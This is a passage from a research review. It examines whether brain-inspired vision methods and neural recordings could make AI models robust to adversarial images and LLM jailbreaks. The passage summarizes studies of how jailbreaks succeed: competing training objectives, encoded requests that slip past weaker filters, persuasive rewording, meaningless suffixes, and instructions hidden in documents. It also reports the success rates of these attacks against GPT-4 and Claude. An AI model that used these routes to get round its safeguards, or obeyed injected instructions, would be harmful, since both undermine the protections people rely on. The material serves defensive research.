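With the smallest training set, the student trained on labels alone scored 45% under attacks with a budget of 0.16. Matching the teacher's similarities raised this to 62%. Adversarial training reached 68%, and adding similarity matching to it gained up to one more percentage point.

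The jump from 45% to 62% is the best evidence for the approach. The second student never saw an attacked example, yet it closed about three quarters of the gap to adversarial training. A student can therefore learn a good deal about handling attacked examples from a teacher's responses to clean ones, presumably because it has to copy how the teacher reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Safarani and colleagues had found something similar with ordinary corruptions. They trained one network partly on corrupted pictures, then trained a second to match its responses to clean pictures, and most of the robustness carried over.

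But the simulation was easier than working with a real brain. The experimenters could read any unit without noise and generate as much data as they liked. The teacher network had also been trained against attacks, and it was the same general kind of system as its students. A brain differs in all these respects. A brain would also have to be a better teacher than an adversarially trained network, which developers can already build. Guo and colleagues' comparison of monkey IT with such networks makes this doubtful, at least for anyone copying IT site by site.

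Noise in neural recordings is another problem. Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10, where matching a robust teacher again helped, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity. Li and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem with mouse data. The cleaned-up predictions protected models against random image noise, but the raw recordings gave no comparable protection.

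Because of these results, Mineault and colleagues call the direct path "rather narrow" in their roadmap, but they still see a possible use for it. In published scaling trends, adversarial training needs roughly twice the computation for each extra point of robust accuracy, so even a small gain on top of it could be worth having. Predictive models could remove much of the noise, and better matching methods might extract more from the same recordings. Mineault and colleagues also want experimenters to record how each stage of the visual system responds to adversarial images, since nearly all the existing training data comes from clean ones.

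### Whether robust networks resemble the brain

If resembling the brain makes networks robust, one might expect networks that are already robust to resemble it more. This seems to be true for V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons better than ordinary networks do.

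The pattern does not hold further along the visual pathway. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks from RobustBench with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Adversarial training had made the networks less similar to ordinary ones, but no more similar to the monkeys' brains.

Part of the trouble may lie in how researchers measure a model's resemblance to the brain. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that a ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust version of it predicted IT responses to natural pictures almost equally well. The experimenters then used each network to design pictures meant to raise or lower the neurons' activity by a chosen amount. The two networks differed dramatically in how well their pictures achieved this.

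If a fragile network and a robust one can match the recordings about equally well, a better match need not bring more robustness, which weakens the case for neural-data regularization. Similarly, in Hoak and colleagues' survey, average brain scores were a poor guide to which networks would withstand an attack. Dapello and colleagues, however, found that robustness increased as their networks became more similar to IT. The two findings may be compatible, because Dapello's team trained networks to resemble IT more closely, while the surveys compared finished networks. The increase in robustness also might not hold under a larger attack budget.

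Models built to predict brain activity are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* tested a range of these models with perturbations of size 3/255. All were highly sensitive, often predicting very different brain responses to two nearly identical pictures. Adversarial training made them more resistant but worse at predicting the brain data. A developer who uses a predictive model to clean up recordings may therefore pass the model's weaknesses on to the network trained on those recordings.

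### How much recording a digital twin needs

In neuroscience, a digital twin of the sensory system is a network that predicts how neurons respond to new pictures or sounds. It usually has a shared core that turns the input into features and a separate readout for each neuron that combines those features into a predicted response.

Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten papers and found that accuracy rises with recording time t along an S-shaped curve:

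share of explainable variation predicted = σ(a · log t + c),

where σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants fitted for each brain area. "Explainable" leaves out the part of a neuron's activity that varies at random between showings of the same picture. Extended to 80%, the curves give about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. A single session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours, so V4 would need implanted electrodes or some way of combining recordings from several days.

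These numbers are for an easy version of the task. Most of the papers used natural still pictures and tested the model on the same sort of pictures it had trained on. The missing 20% could include the responses that matter under attack. The estimates also assume that the animal's brain stays the same throughout, and they don't extend to IT, where Dapello and colleagues got their results.

The hours are for fitting single neurons, and the core improves far more slowly with more data. In one set of mouse recordings, the roadmap estimates a slope of 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout would take roughly 185 times as much for the core (2^(1.13/0.15)). This comparison is rough because it treats equal movements along the two S-shaped curves as equal improvements. The core is the part an engineer would want to reuse, since it holds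 the features common to many neurons.

A core can be trained on data from many animals. According to Mineault and colleagues, a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues learned its core from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. With that core, a model fitted to 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse was as accurate as one built from 76 minutes of that mouse's data alone. Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a network purely to imitate neural activity at scale and then tested it with adversarial attacks, so accurate prediction of neural activity is not yet evidence of robustness.

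### Recordings are growing more slowly than AI

The roadmap also estimates how fast recording technology is improving. Since 1990, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes has doubled about every 5.2 years. For calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent signal from active neurons, the doubling time is about 1.6 years. Suppose, for comparison, that the computation used to train leading AI models doubles every eight months. Over five years, the three would grow as follows:

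| | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2^(5/5.2) ≈ 2 times |
| Neurons recorded with calcium imaging | 1.6 years | 2^(5/1.6) ≈ 9 times |
| AI training computation (assumed rate) | 8 months | 2^(60/8) ≈ 180 times |

The roadmap projects that, on these trends, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes and 10 million with imaging will be within reach by 2035. It also notes that its count ignores signal quality. Electrode recordings are fairly consistent in quality, while imaging varies widely, so imaging, the fastest-growing technique, may also produce some of the noisiest data. Given the effect of noise in the CIFAR-10 simulation, recording ten times as many neurons could be much less useful than it sounds.

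Brain data could still be useful despite growing more slowly than computation if a fixed set of recordings could teach a network a general way of processing images. The main evidence against this so far is the failure to transfer to new kinds of object, but that result comes from only 188 neurons and a narrow set of pictures. A larger recording with many more categories would be a better test.

Existing public data would be of limited use for training models on primate brain activity. Mineault and colleagues count about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings in animals, where a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour. More than 94% of this is in ten data sets, which come mostly from zebrafish and mice. Only one of the ten comes from macaques.

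Data from people is scarcer still, because surgeons rarely place electrodes in the human visual cortex. Brain scans are much easier to collect, and researchers have tried using them to defend CLIP, but each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons. The roadmap suggests training on macaque recordings first and then adjusting the model with human scans.

It also recommends large online experiments to measure which small changes to a picture affect what people see. If later parts of the brain correct errors in IT, as some of the monkey experiments hint, people's answers would reflect the correction, while a network trained to copy recordings from IT would learn the errors too.

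## Which jailbreaks resemble errors of sight

Circuits copied from biology, multi-resolution inputs and training on brain recordings all aim to stop a network from misreading a picture. They can help against jailbreaks only when the model has misread something. Often it doesn't seem to have, since it gives a relevant answer to the forbidden request, which it could hardly do if it had mistaken the request for something else.

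### Misreading a request and agreeing to it

In an attack on an image classifier, the picture barely changes, so the correct label stays the same and any other answer is an error. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak without limiting how much the prompt can change. Developers have trained the model to refuse a request P. The attacker submits a different prompt, P′, and succeeds if the model's response is on topic for P. They write that jailbreaks aim to "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors", and a person can usually understand one.

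Two different failures can produce this result. Let h(x) = 1 if the model's internal activity marks a prompt x as harmful, and let r(x) = 1 if the model refuses it. When a harmful prompt gets an answer, r(x) = 0, and there are two possibilities:

- h(x) = 0: the harm did not register, so the model treated the prompt like any harmless one.
- h(x) = 1: the harm registered, and the model answered anyway.

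A jailbreak that works because the model fails to detect harm is at least loosely like an error of sight. If the model detected the harm and complied anyway, the error was in the decision, and sharper perception would not have helped. Detection is a matter of degree in real models, so a very faint signal of harm could count as either failure.

The argument from biology applies only to errors that human perception avoids, and a wrong decision about a correctly read request is not obviously one of them. An advocate of the visual analogy could object that refusing is a kind of classification. If the model sorts prompts into "answer" and "refuse", every jailbreak is an input that it has put in the wrong class. That description is legitimate and explains why some tools from image research, such as adversarial training, can be adapted to text, but it gives no reason to look to the visual cortex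 for a remedy.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots. They call one of them competing objectives. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Their example is the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which has roughly this form:

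J = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(text)].

Here R(x, y) is the score for giving answer y to prompt x, and E is an average. The KL term measures how far training has moved the model π from its starting point π₀, and the last term rewards π for predicting ordinary text well. The constants β and γ set the weights of those two terms. Safety enters only through R, and even there it trades off against helpfulness. An attacker can therefore look for prompts on which a refusal would score badly on everything except safety.

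The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, covers far more formats, languages and topics than safety training does. If only pretraining covered a prompt's format, language or topic, the model can follow the prompt but has never learned to refuse it.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. The best combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94%, and another combination got Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one technique worked on each of these two models. On 317 further requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

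In two of the techniques, Wei and colleagues also altered the part that was supposed to set the objectives against each other. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% with one technique and from 25% to zero with the other, which supports the explanation. The evidence is still indirect because they could not look inside these closed models. All three models are also now several generations old.

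In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude refused every attack from one popular family of jailbreaks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods still worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read one encoded format and gave unclear replies 91% of the time, whereas GPT-4 could read it and complied with 34% of the requests, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't remove these weaknesses and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

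Later work has mostly refined these two causes. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* finds that the loss function of direct preference optimization, a common training method, is poorly suited to teaching refusal. It proposes separate training objectives for refusing, even partway through an unsafe answer, and for forgetting harmful knowledge. On mismatched generalisation, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the domains of language covered in training to specify more precisely when safeguards fail. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both causes to multimodal models.

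Mismatched generalisation has a fairly close counterpart in vision. Mineault and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to networks learning fragile regularities along with sound ones. A language model that learns to refuse from a narrow set of examples may likewise depend on the usual wording of harmful requests. Veerabadran and colleagues give richer experience as one reason for human robustness, and the obvious remedy for the language model is broader safety training. Neither richer experience nor broader training requires copying a brain circuit. Competing objectives are harder to fit into the analogy, because an ordinary image classifier has no second goal that a misclassification could serve.

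### Whether the harm registers

Researchers can look for signs of harm in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined these states in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Hidden states at the end of the user's request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that a chat system adds, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

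The team turned the clusters into a score for harm:

H(x) = average over layers of [ cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless) ],

where h is the hidden state at the end of request x, and each μ is the average hidden state for 100 example requests of that kind. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If H(x) is above zero, the request lies closer to the harmful examples.

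Such a correlation might not reflect anything the model uses, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the hidden states for harmless requests in the harmful direction, the models began to answer "Certainly". When they pushed them towards refusal, the models generally still answered "No". The models' assessment of harm is therefore at least partly separate from their tendency to refuse.

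The table shows how often the harm score was above zero when a model had answered a harmful request.

| How the request got past the model | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string found by automated search | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Ready-made template around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |
| No jailbreak technique | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

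Persuasive rewording, which looks like ordinary prose, was the technique that most often kept the harm from registering. The harm almost always registered with the meaningless strings, even though a program finds them using gradients, which makes them the closest thing in text to an adversarial perturbation. This is nearly the opposite of what the visual analogy suggests. Llama Guard 3, a separate Meta model that screens prompts, did even worse on the persuasive prompts, catching between 0% and 17.8% of them.

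On harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the score was correct in 78.5% to 100% of cases, so it does not simply mark everything as harmful. But the percentages depend on a cut-off of zero, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not be right, because the clusters probably overlap.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, reached a similar conclusion with five open models, nine kinds of jailbreak and 32,600 jailbreak prompts. They compared hidden states for harmful and harmless requests and called the main direction of difference a "toxic concept". They compared jailbreaks with plain harmful requests in the same way to find a "jailbreak concept". They then looked up which words the model's output layer associates with each direction. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction was associated with words such as "caution" and "warning", both for plain harmful requests and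 for several kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreak direction was often associated with "sure" or "yes". On their account, the model still represents a jailbreak prompt as harmful, but the jailbreak adds a push to comply that outweighs this.

The word lists support this unevenly. For five of the nine kinds of jailbreak, the words for the toxic direction in that model include no clear warning. The detector built on the two directions had an average accuracy of 0.95 after the team calibrated it on 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts for each kind of attack.

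Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also changed the hidden states while the models were running. Strengthening the toxic direction and weakening the jailbreak direction cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 2%. With only one of the two changes, 12% or 13% of attacks still succeeded. The result is hard to interpret because each change helps so much on its own. If strengthening the toxic direction is nearly enough, perhaps that direction was too weak before, which is closer to poor perception than to a bad decision.

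In one of their control tests, they replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreak prompts with something harmless and left the jailbreak wrapping around it unchanged. Three of the models marked between 3% and 9% of these prompts as toxic, but Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B marked about 81%. This raises a more basic doubt, because in those two models the supposed signal of harm was mostly responding to the wrapping.

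Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, trained simple detectors called linear probes on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. If a is a head's output at the end of the prompt, its probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where σ is the logistic function and training sets w and b. The final score averages the 16 most accurate heads. The team worked with 12 models of 7 to 20 billion weights and tested detection on 13 data sets. The best version had a mean accuracy of 0.92, level with GPT-5-mini when that model judged the same prompts.

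The signal also persisted in models that other developers had fine-tuned without safety data, and even in one fine-tuned for malicious uses. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 still refused harmful requests, or gave only slight help, more than 45% of the time. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn the distinction during pretraining, before anyone teaches them to refuse.

A probe shows that a trained classifier can find the information, but not that the model acts on it. Accuracy also fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 on a set that mixes forbidden questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.76 on the same set, so the distinction is hard for other detectors too. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so these figures provide little evidence of how well the signal would hold up under an adaptive attack.

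*HARC* (2026) gives partial support from other models. It finds that the internal directions for harm and refusal separate in certain layers across five model families. It only hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that many jailbreaks, particularly those that use meaningless strings, are failures of decision. But "recognising harm" may overstate what the models do. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work in which internal features for harm often corresponded to dangerous trigger words. A signal that depends on such words would miss a request that avoids them, which could explain why persuasive rewording worked so well. All the models in these experiments are also far smaller than frontier models, whose developers rarely let outsiders inspect the hidden states.

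### Six types of input

In their survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) sort defences by where they act. Some act at the "perception layer", while others act on how the model generates its answer or on its weights. Jailbreak inputs also differ in how far perception is the problem.

| Type of input | Does the analogy with sight hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images or sound | Mostly | The change can be slight, a person still sees or hears the same thing, and the right response stays the same. |
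| Meaningless character strings | Partly | A person would skip the string and read the same request. But the string is in plain view, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harm nearly always registered. |
| Unusual encodings | Hardly | The model decodes the request correctly, while a person might be unable to read it. The gap is in what safety training covered. |
| Plausible reframing | Hardly | The words are clear to everyone. The difficulty is whether to believe the stated purpose, and a true purpose can change the right response. |
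| Persuasion over several turns | Hardly | Each message may be easy to understand and harmless alone. The harm may fail to register, but people are open to persuasion as well. |
| Instructions hidden in documents | No | The model reads the text correctly but treats it as a command from someone entitled to give one. |

Even for images, the analogy covers two different effects. In the sea turtle example from Fort and Lakshminarayanan, commercial models misidentified what the picture showed. An attacker can also alter a picture to make the model more likely to comply with a written request, and the model may still describe that picture correctly. A more robust vision encoder could help in both cases, because the altered picture has to pass through it.

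Searching for a meaningless string that jailbreaks a model resembles searching for an image perturbation, although the resulting failure does not resemble an error of sight. Methods that make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input might therefore help against these strings, but for mathematical rather than biological reasons. People ignore such strings because they mean nothing, which has little to do with how the visual cortex works.

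Encoded requests can exploit a real failure of perception, but in the filter rather than the main model. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter weaker than the model it guards may be unable to read an encoded request that the model follows easily. The filter lacks an ability that the main model already has, so a developer can fix the problem with a more capable filter.

A model that summarises a document receives the user's request and the document's contents as one sequence of text, and it has to work out which sentences have the authority of instructions and which are only material to summarise. Reading the text more accurately does not settle this, because an instruction hidden in the document can be worded exactly like one from the user.

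How much a theory of perception would help therefore depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who can type to a chatbot can use most of these routes, so blocking the image route would achieve little. Blocking it would matter more for a system that processes images from strangers but takes instructions only from its owner.

### How well people resist manipulation

The main weakness of the existence proof in vision is that nobody has managed to design altered pictures directly against a human viewer. This gap hardly exists for language, because fraudsters write messages to deceive people, keep the ones that work, and adjust them when their targets catch on.

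Phishing messages imitate a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe sending ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds, which appeared when someone clicked. Trained employees failed the later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the yearly security course made no significant difference either.

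The content of the message made a much larger difference. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their email password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. Even a fairly careful person can end up in that half. If someone has the same independent chance p of clicking on each of ten messages, the chance of at least one click is

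1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%.

Clicking a link is a milder failure than handing over a password. The employees were also reading their email during a working day, and many might have noticed the deception with more time, just as people do better with altered pictures when they can look longer. But an attacker can choose a busy moment, and the trial fairly represents how people read most of their messages.

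Research on persuasion supports the same conclusion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

Being persuaded isn't always a mistake, and giving money may be sensible. The result compares persuaders with one another, so it doesn't measure how often people resist, but it suggests that their resistance depends on who is persuading them. Tests that use only human persuaders may overestimate people's resistance, just as testing with a weak attack overestimates a classifier's robustness.

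Language models, for their part, respond to many of the persuasion techniques that work on people.

### Memory, suspicion and other people

A defender of the human example can reply that these studies test people when they are most vulnerable. Outside an experiment, someone who receives a strange request can put it off, ask a colleague or ring the supposed sender on a known number. People remember who deceived them. They also work within institutions that limit the damage, such as by requiring two signatures on a large payment.

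People have another advantage, unrelated to judgement, in that they remember earlier attempts and grow suspicious. An attacker therefore can't try thousands of messages on one person from the same starting point. A chatbot without memory between conversations starts afresh with each one. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the formula used above for phishing messages gives a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. A person equally vulnerable to any single attempt would be much safer, because the attacker would get far fewer attempts.

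The protection is weaker for an organisation, because attackers can move on to the next employee. If all 19,500 people in the San Diego trial had received the less effective of the password and holiday messages, about 350 would have clicked. Employees differ, though, and whatever fools one will fail on most of the rest. Copies of a model are identical, so a jailbreak that works on one is likely to work on all.

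Humans are therefore weak evidence that a system can resist most text attacks. They do show that resistance to some types of input is possible, since a person would presumably not be moved by a meaningless string and might well be suspicious of an encoded request. But that resistance comes from common sense about other people's intentions, and nobody has identified a neural mechanism for it that an engineer could copy. Persuasion and plausible stories fool people in much the same way as they fool the models. A developer who reproduced human judgement perfectly would also reproduce its openness to persuasion, and attackers could then start over as many times as they liked.

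In these cases, people are protected mainly by records of past attempts, second opinions and limits on what one person can authorise. Developers can build equivalents, such as a log that links one user's repeated attempts or a separate check before a risky action. These safeguards are modelled on organisations rather than nervous systems, so recordings from visual cortex are no guide to designing them. Developers have to establish their value by testing them against attackers who know they are there.

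## Protecting the image input of multimodal models

Visual neuroscience has the best chance of helping a frontier model at the image input, because altered pictures are the kind of jailbreak that most resembles a visual error. The vision encoder is much like the image classifiers in the earlier experiments, so engineers could in principle add several of the same mechanisms to it, but hardly anyone seems to have tried. One team has defended CLIP, the encoder in many multimodal models, using scans of a human brain. Another has given multimodal models a retina-like way of sampling pictures, but did not test it against attacks. Research on adversarially trained encoders and on non-biological input defences is much further along.

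### From pixels to the language model

Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM* (2026), give the details of a picture's path through models built like LLaVA, a family of open multimodal models:

1. The system scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14.
2. The vision encoder, usually CLIP's, turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It also produces one vector that summarises the whole picture.
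3. The connecting layer passes the 576 patch vectors on to the language model. Most systems discard the summary vector at this point.

A defence that resamples, masks or reconstructs the picture, such as SAFER-AiD's glimpses, would go before step 2 and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A front end modelled on V1 would replace the first layer of the encoder. The developer would apply a penalty for departing from brain recordings while training the encoder. A defence can also correct the vectors after the encoder has produced them.

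Unlike an image classifier, a multimodal model feeds its encoder's output to a language model trained to use CLIP's vectors. A changed encoder therefore has to produce nearly the same vectors for ordinary pictures, or the developer has to retrain the parts that follow it. VOneNet needed such retraining, which would take far more compute with a large language model attached.

### Defending CLIP with brain scans

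CLIP learned from 400 million examples to match pictures with their captions, representing each picture and caption as a vector. An attack on CLIP changes a picture slightly to push its vector away from its caption's vector. Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, tried to reverse this effect using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

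They took 9,841 samples from one person who had viewed everyday photographs in a scanner, and kept 982 of them for testing. An existing decoder called MindBridge turned each scan into an estimate of CLIP's vector for the photograph. The team also made four altered copies of each photograph, for example by rotating or blurring it. A small network g then learned to combine the two sources by minimising

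L = 1 − cos( g(b, a), v ),

where b is the vector decoded from the scan, a is CLIP's vector for the photograph or one of its copies, and v is CLIP's vector for the original photograph. Training used no attacked pictures.

The attacks had budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. In the main test, each system had to pick the right caption for a photograph from those in the test set. The table gives results for PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack.

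| System | Average rank of the right caption, attacked | Right caption first, attacked | Right caption first, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 494 | 1.1% | 48.5% |
| With brain scans | 197 | 1.9% | 46.1% |
| Same design without scans | 462 | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| Small network trained on PGD-attacked pictures | 145 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Guessing would give a rank of about 492, so the scans made a real difference to the average, but the system still chose the wrong caption for 98% of attacked pictures. At the smaller budget, PGD moved plain CLIP's vectors less far from their clean values than the defence did (a cosine similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.75).

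Much of the gain comes from the design of the test. The defence needs a scan during use as well as training, and the scan came from a person looking at the clean photograph. The attacker altered only the copy that went to CLIP, so the scan still gave the network a rough description of the right answer.

That description is informative by itself. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of scans and found that a simple linear decoder identified the photograph a person had viewed on the first attempt 20% of the time. Matching a scan to a photograph is easier than matching it to a caption, so the 20% and the 1.9% are not directly comparable. But the scan alone might have done as well under attack as the full defence, and Nakajima and colleagues did not include that version in their comparisons.

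The adversarially trained baseline was also too easy to beat. It was a small network placed on top of an unchanged CLIP, and it was almost useless on clean pictures. Developers who use adversarial training on CLIP train the encoder itself. The team also computed its attacks against plain CLIP, so none of the results show how the combined system would fare against an adaptive attack.

One reviewer of Nakajima and colleagues' paper also asked how much the result depended on the choice of MindBridge and on a single person's brain, and wanted a standard test of ImageNet classification under attack. The other reviewer asked for evidence that brain activity stays the same when a person views an attacked picture. The published version supports that assumption with measures of image quality, which indicate that people would not notice the changes, but it includes no brain scans of anyone viewing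 attacked pictures. Both reviewers were satisfied after revisions.

Nakajima and colleagues agree that scanning someone for every picture is impractical. They hope to train a model on scans and pictures together and then run it on pictures alone. That would properly test whether brain data can make CLIP more robust, because the model would have to learn something general from the scans.

### Retina-like sampling

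Debnath, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMind*, borrow from the way the visual cortex gives more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges. Their method warps a picture so that important regions take up more room, keeps a small share of evenly spaced pixels, fills in the gaps and reverses the warp. The result is sharp in the important regions and blurred elsewhere. The warp is a Möbius transformation,

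z = (aw + b) / (cw + d),

where w is a point's original position, written as a complex number, and z is its new one. The four numbers a, b, c and d determine which part of the picture grows. LLMind adjusts them for each picture, partly by checking whether a multimodal model answers questions about the result correctly.

LLMind aims to reduce the number of pixels a model needs by choosing where in a picture to look. On one set of questions about everyday pictures, Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, answered 87% correctly with the full picture. With 5% of the pixels, it answered 74% correctly using LLMind, 60% using evenly spread pixels, and 58% using a fixed sharp centre, the simplest imitation of the eye. The benefit in this test came from choosing where to look, but the correct answers helped LLMind make that choice. A system in ordinary use would not have those answers, so some of the gain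 may be lost.

Debnath and colleagues tested only question answering, with no adversarial pictures or jailbreaks. Discarding 95% of the pixels might well remove part of a perturbation, as dropping pixels seemed to do in SAFER-AiD. But gradients can pass through their sampling step, so a white-box attacker could design a perturbation that survives the warp. These gradients would at least make the method easier to test fairly than defences built on hard choices, which block them. The method is also slow, taking about 4.75 seconds for each step that uses the model's answers.

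### Adversarially trained encoders

The main rival to any brain-inspired encoder is an adversarially trained version of CLIP. In 2022, Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on attacked pictures and uses text labels to define the right answer. Reliance on text reportedly weakened CLIP's ability to handle tasks it had not been trained for. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues avoided labels with a method called FARE. As Bok and colleagues describe it, the loss for a picture x is

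L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², taken over all z within ε of x,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder. At each step, the developer searches for the altered picture z whose vector strays furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture, then adjusts φ to bring it back.

This addresses the problem of replacing an encoder, because the new vectors stay close to the old ones and a language model trained on CLIP should still be able to use them. Neural-data regularization has a similar form, with an animal's brain activity in place of φ₀, but it usually leaves out the search for the worst altered picture, which trains the encoder against attacks.

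Later work does the adversarial training earlier and on a much larger scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports significant benefits from training an encoder adversarially on large amounts of pictures and text before connecting it to a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders of different sizes by fitting a linear map from each one's vectors to CLIP's. The largest, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were trained adversarially on captioned web pictures and then on ImageNet, and they kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise things without further training. Medium-sized encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet-scale data alone were harder to connect because they had never learned to relate pictures to text.

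A large training dataset therefore seems very important for keeping a robust encoder useful. This fits the suggestion that people owe some of their robustness to richer experience. It also suggests that brain datasets would need to be much larger, since the largest experiments on matching neural recordings used a few thousand or tens of thousands of pictures.

### Robustness first, likeness to the brain second

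Bok and colleagues tested whether making a model more robust also makes it more brain-like, the converse of what neural-data regularization assumes. They compared five versions of the same CLIP encoder: the original, and FARE and TeCoA versions trained at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. For each version, they trained a linear decoder to predict the encoder's vector for a photograph from a brain scan of someone viewing it, keeping everything else the same.

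They also compared scans and encoders without a decoder, by correlating similarity matrices like those that Li and colleagues used with mice.

| Encoder | Correlation with similarities in the scans | Viewed photograph identified first, everyday scenes | Viewed photograph identified first, unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.285 | 20% | 29% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0.350 | 30% | 34% |
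| FARE, 4/255 | 0.366 | 33% | 37% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0.386 | 27% | 42% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0.425 | 30% | 52% |

The last column comes from a second data set of five people, which tested the decoder on pictures of kinds of objects it had not been trained on. Every robust encoder did better than the original on all three measures, and stronger adversarial training gave higher scores within each method. One would expect this pattern if adversarial training itself made the encoder's vectors more like human brain activity.

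Both methods fine-tune CLIP on additional pictures, but the experiment has no version fine-tuned in the same way on clean pictures only, so some of the change could come from the extra training. This is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the 2/255 and 4/255 versions produce different results and differ mainly in the strength of the attacks.

It is also unclear whether this likeness is to the brain itself or only to brain scans. Scans lose fine detail, so an encoder that has learned to ignore fine detail might match them better for that reason alone. In the earlier surveys of finished networks, robust ones were not reliably closer to human scans or to macaque V4 and IT. Bok and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because its encoders share one architecture, but it covers only one family of models.

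Even so, the finding weakens the case for training encoders on brain data. It supports the simpler explanation of Hoak and colleagues' results, that adversarial training produces both the robustness and the similarity to the brain. A developer can also make CLIP more brain-like without brain data, by training it on adversarial images. The finding doesn't rule out that becoming more brain-like also makes a model more robust, as in the gains that Dapello and colleagues got from monkey recordings under very weak attacks.

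### Masking patches and stating the intention

Some defences need no training and leave the encoder unchanged. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into 16 squares, uses a separate network to measure how relevant each is to the user's request, and blacks out the three least relevant. It also instructs the model to state the essential intention of the request, with attention to safety and law, before answering.

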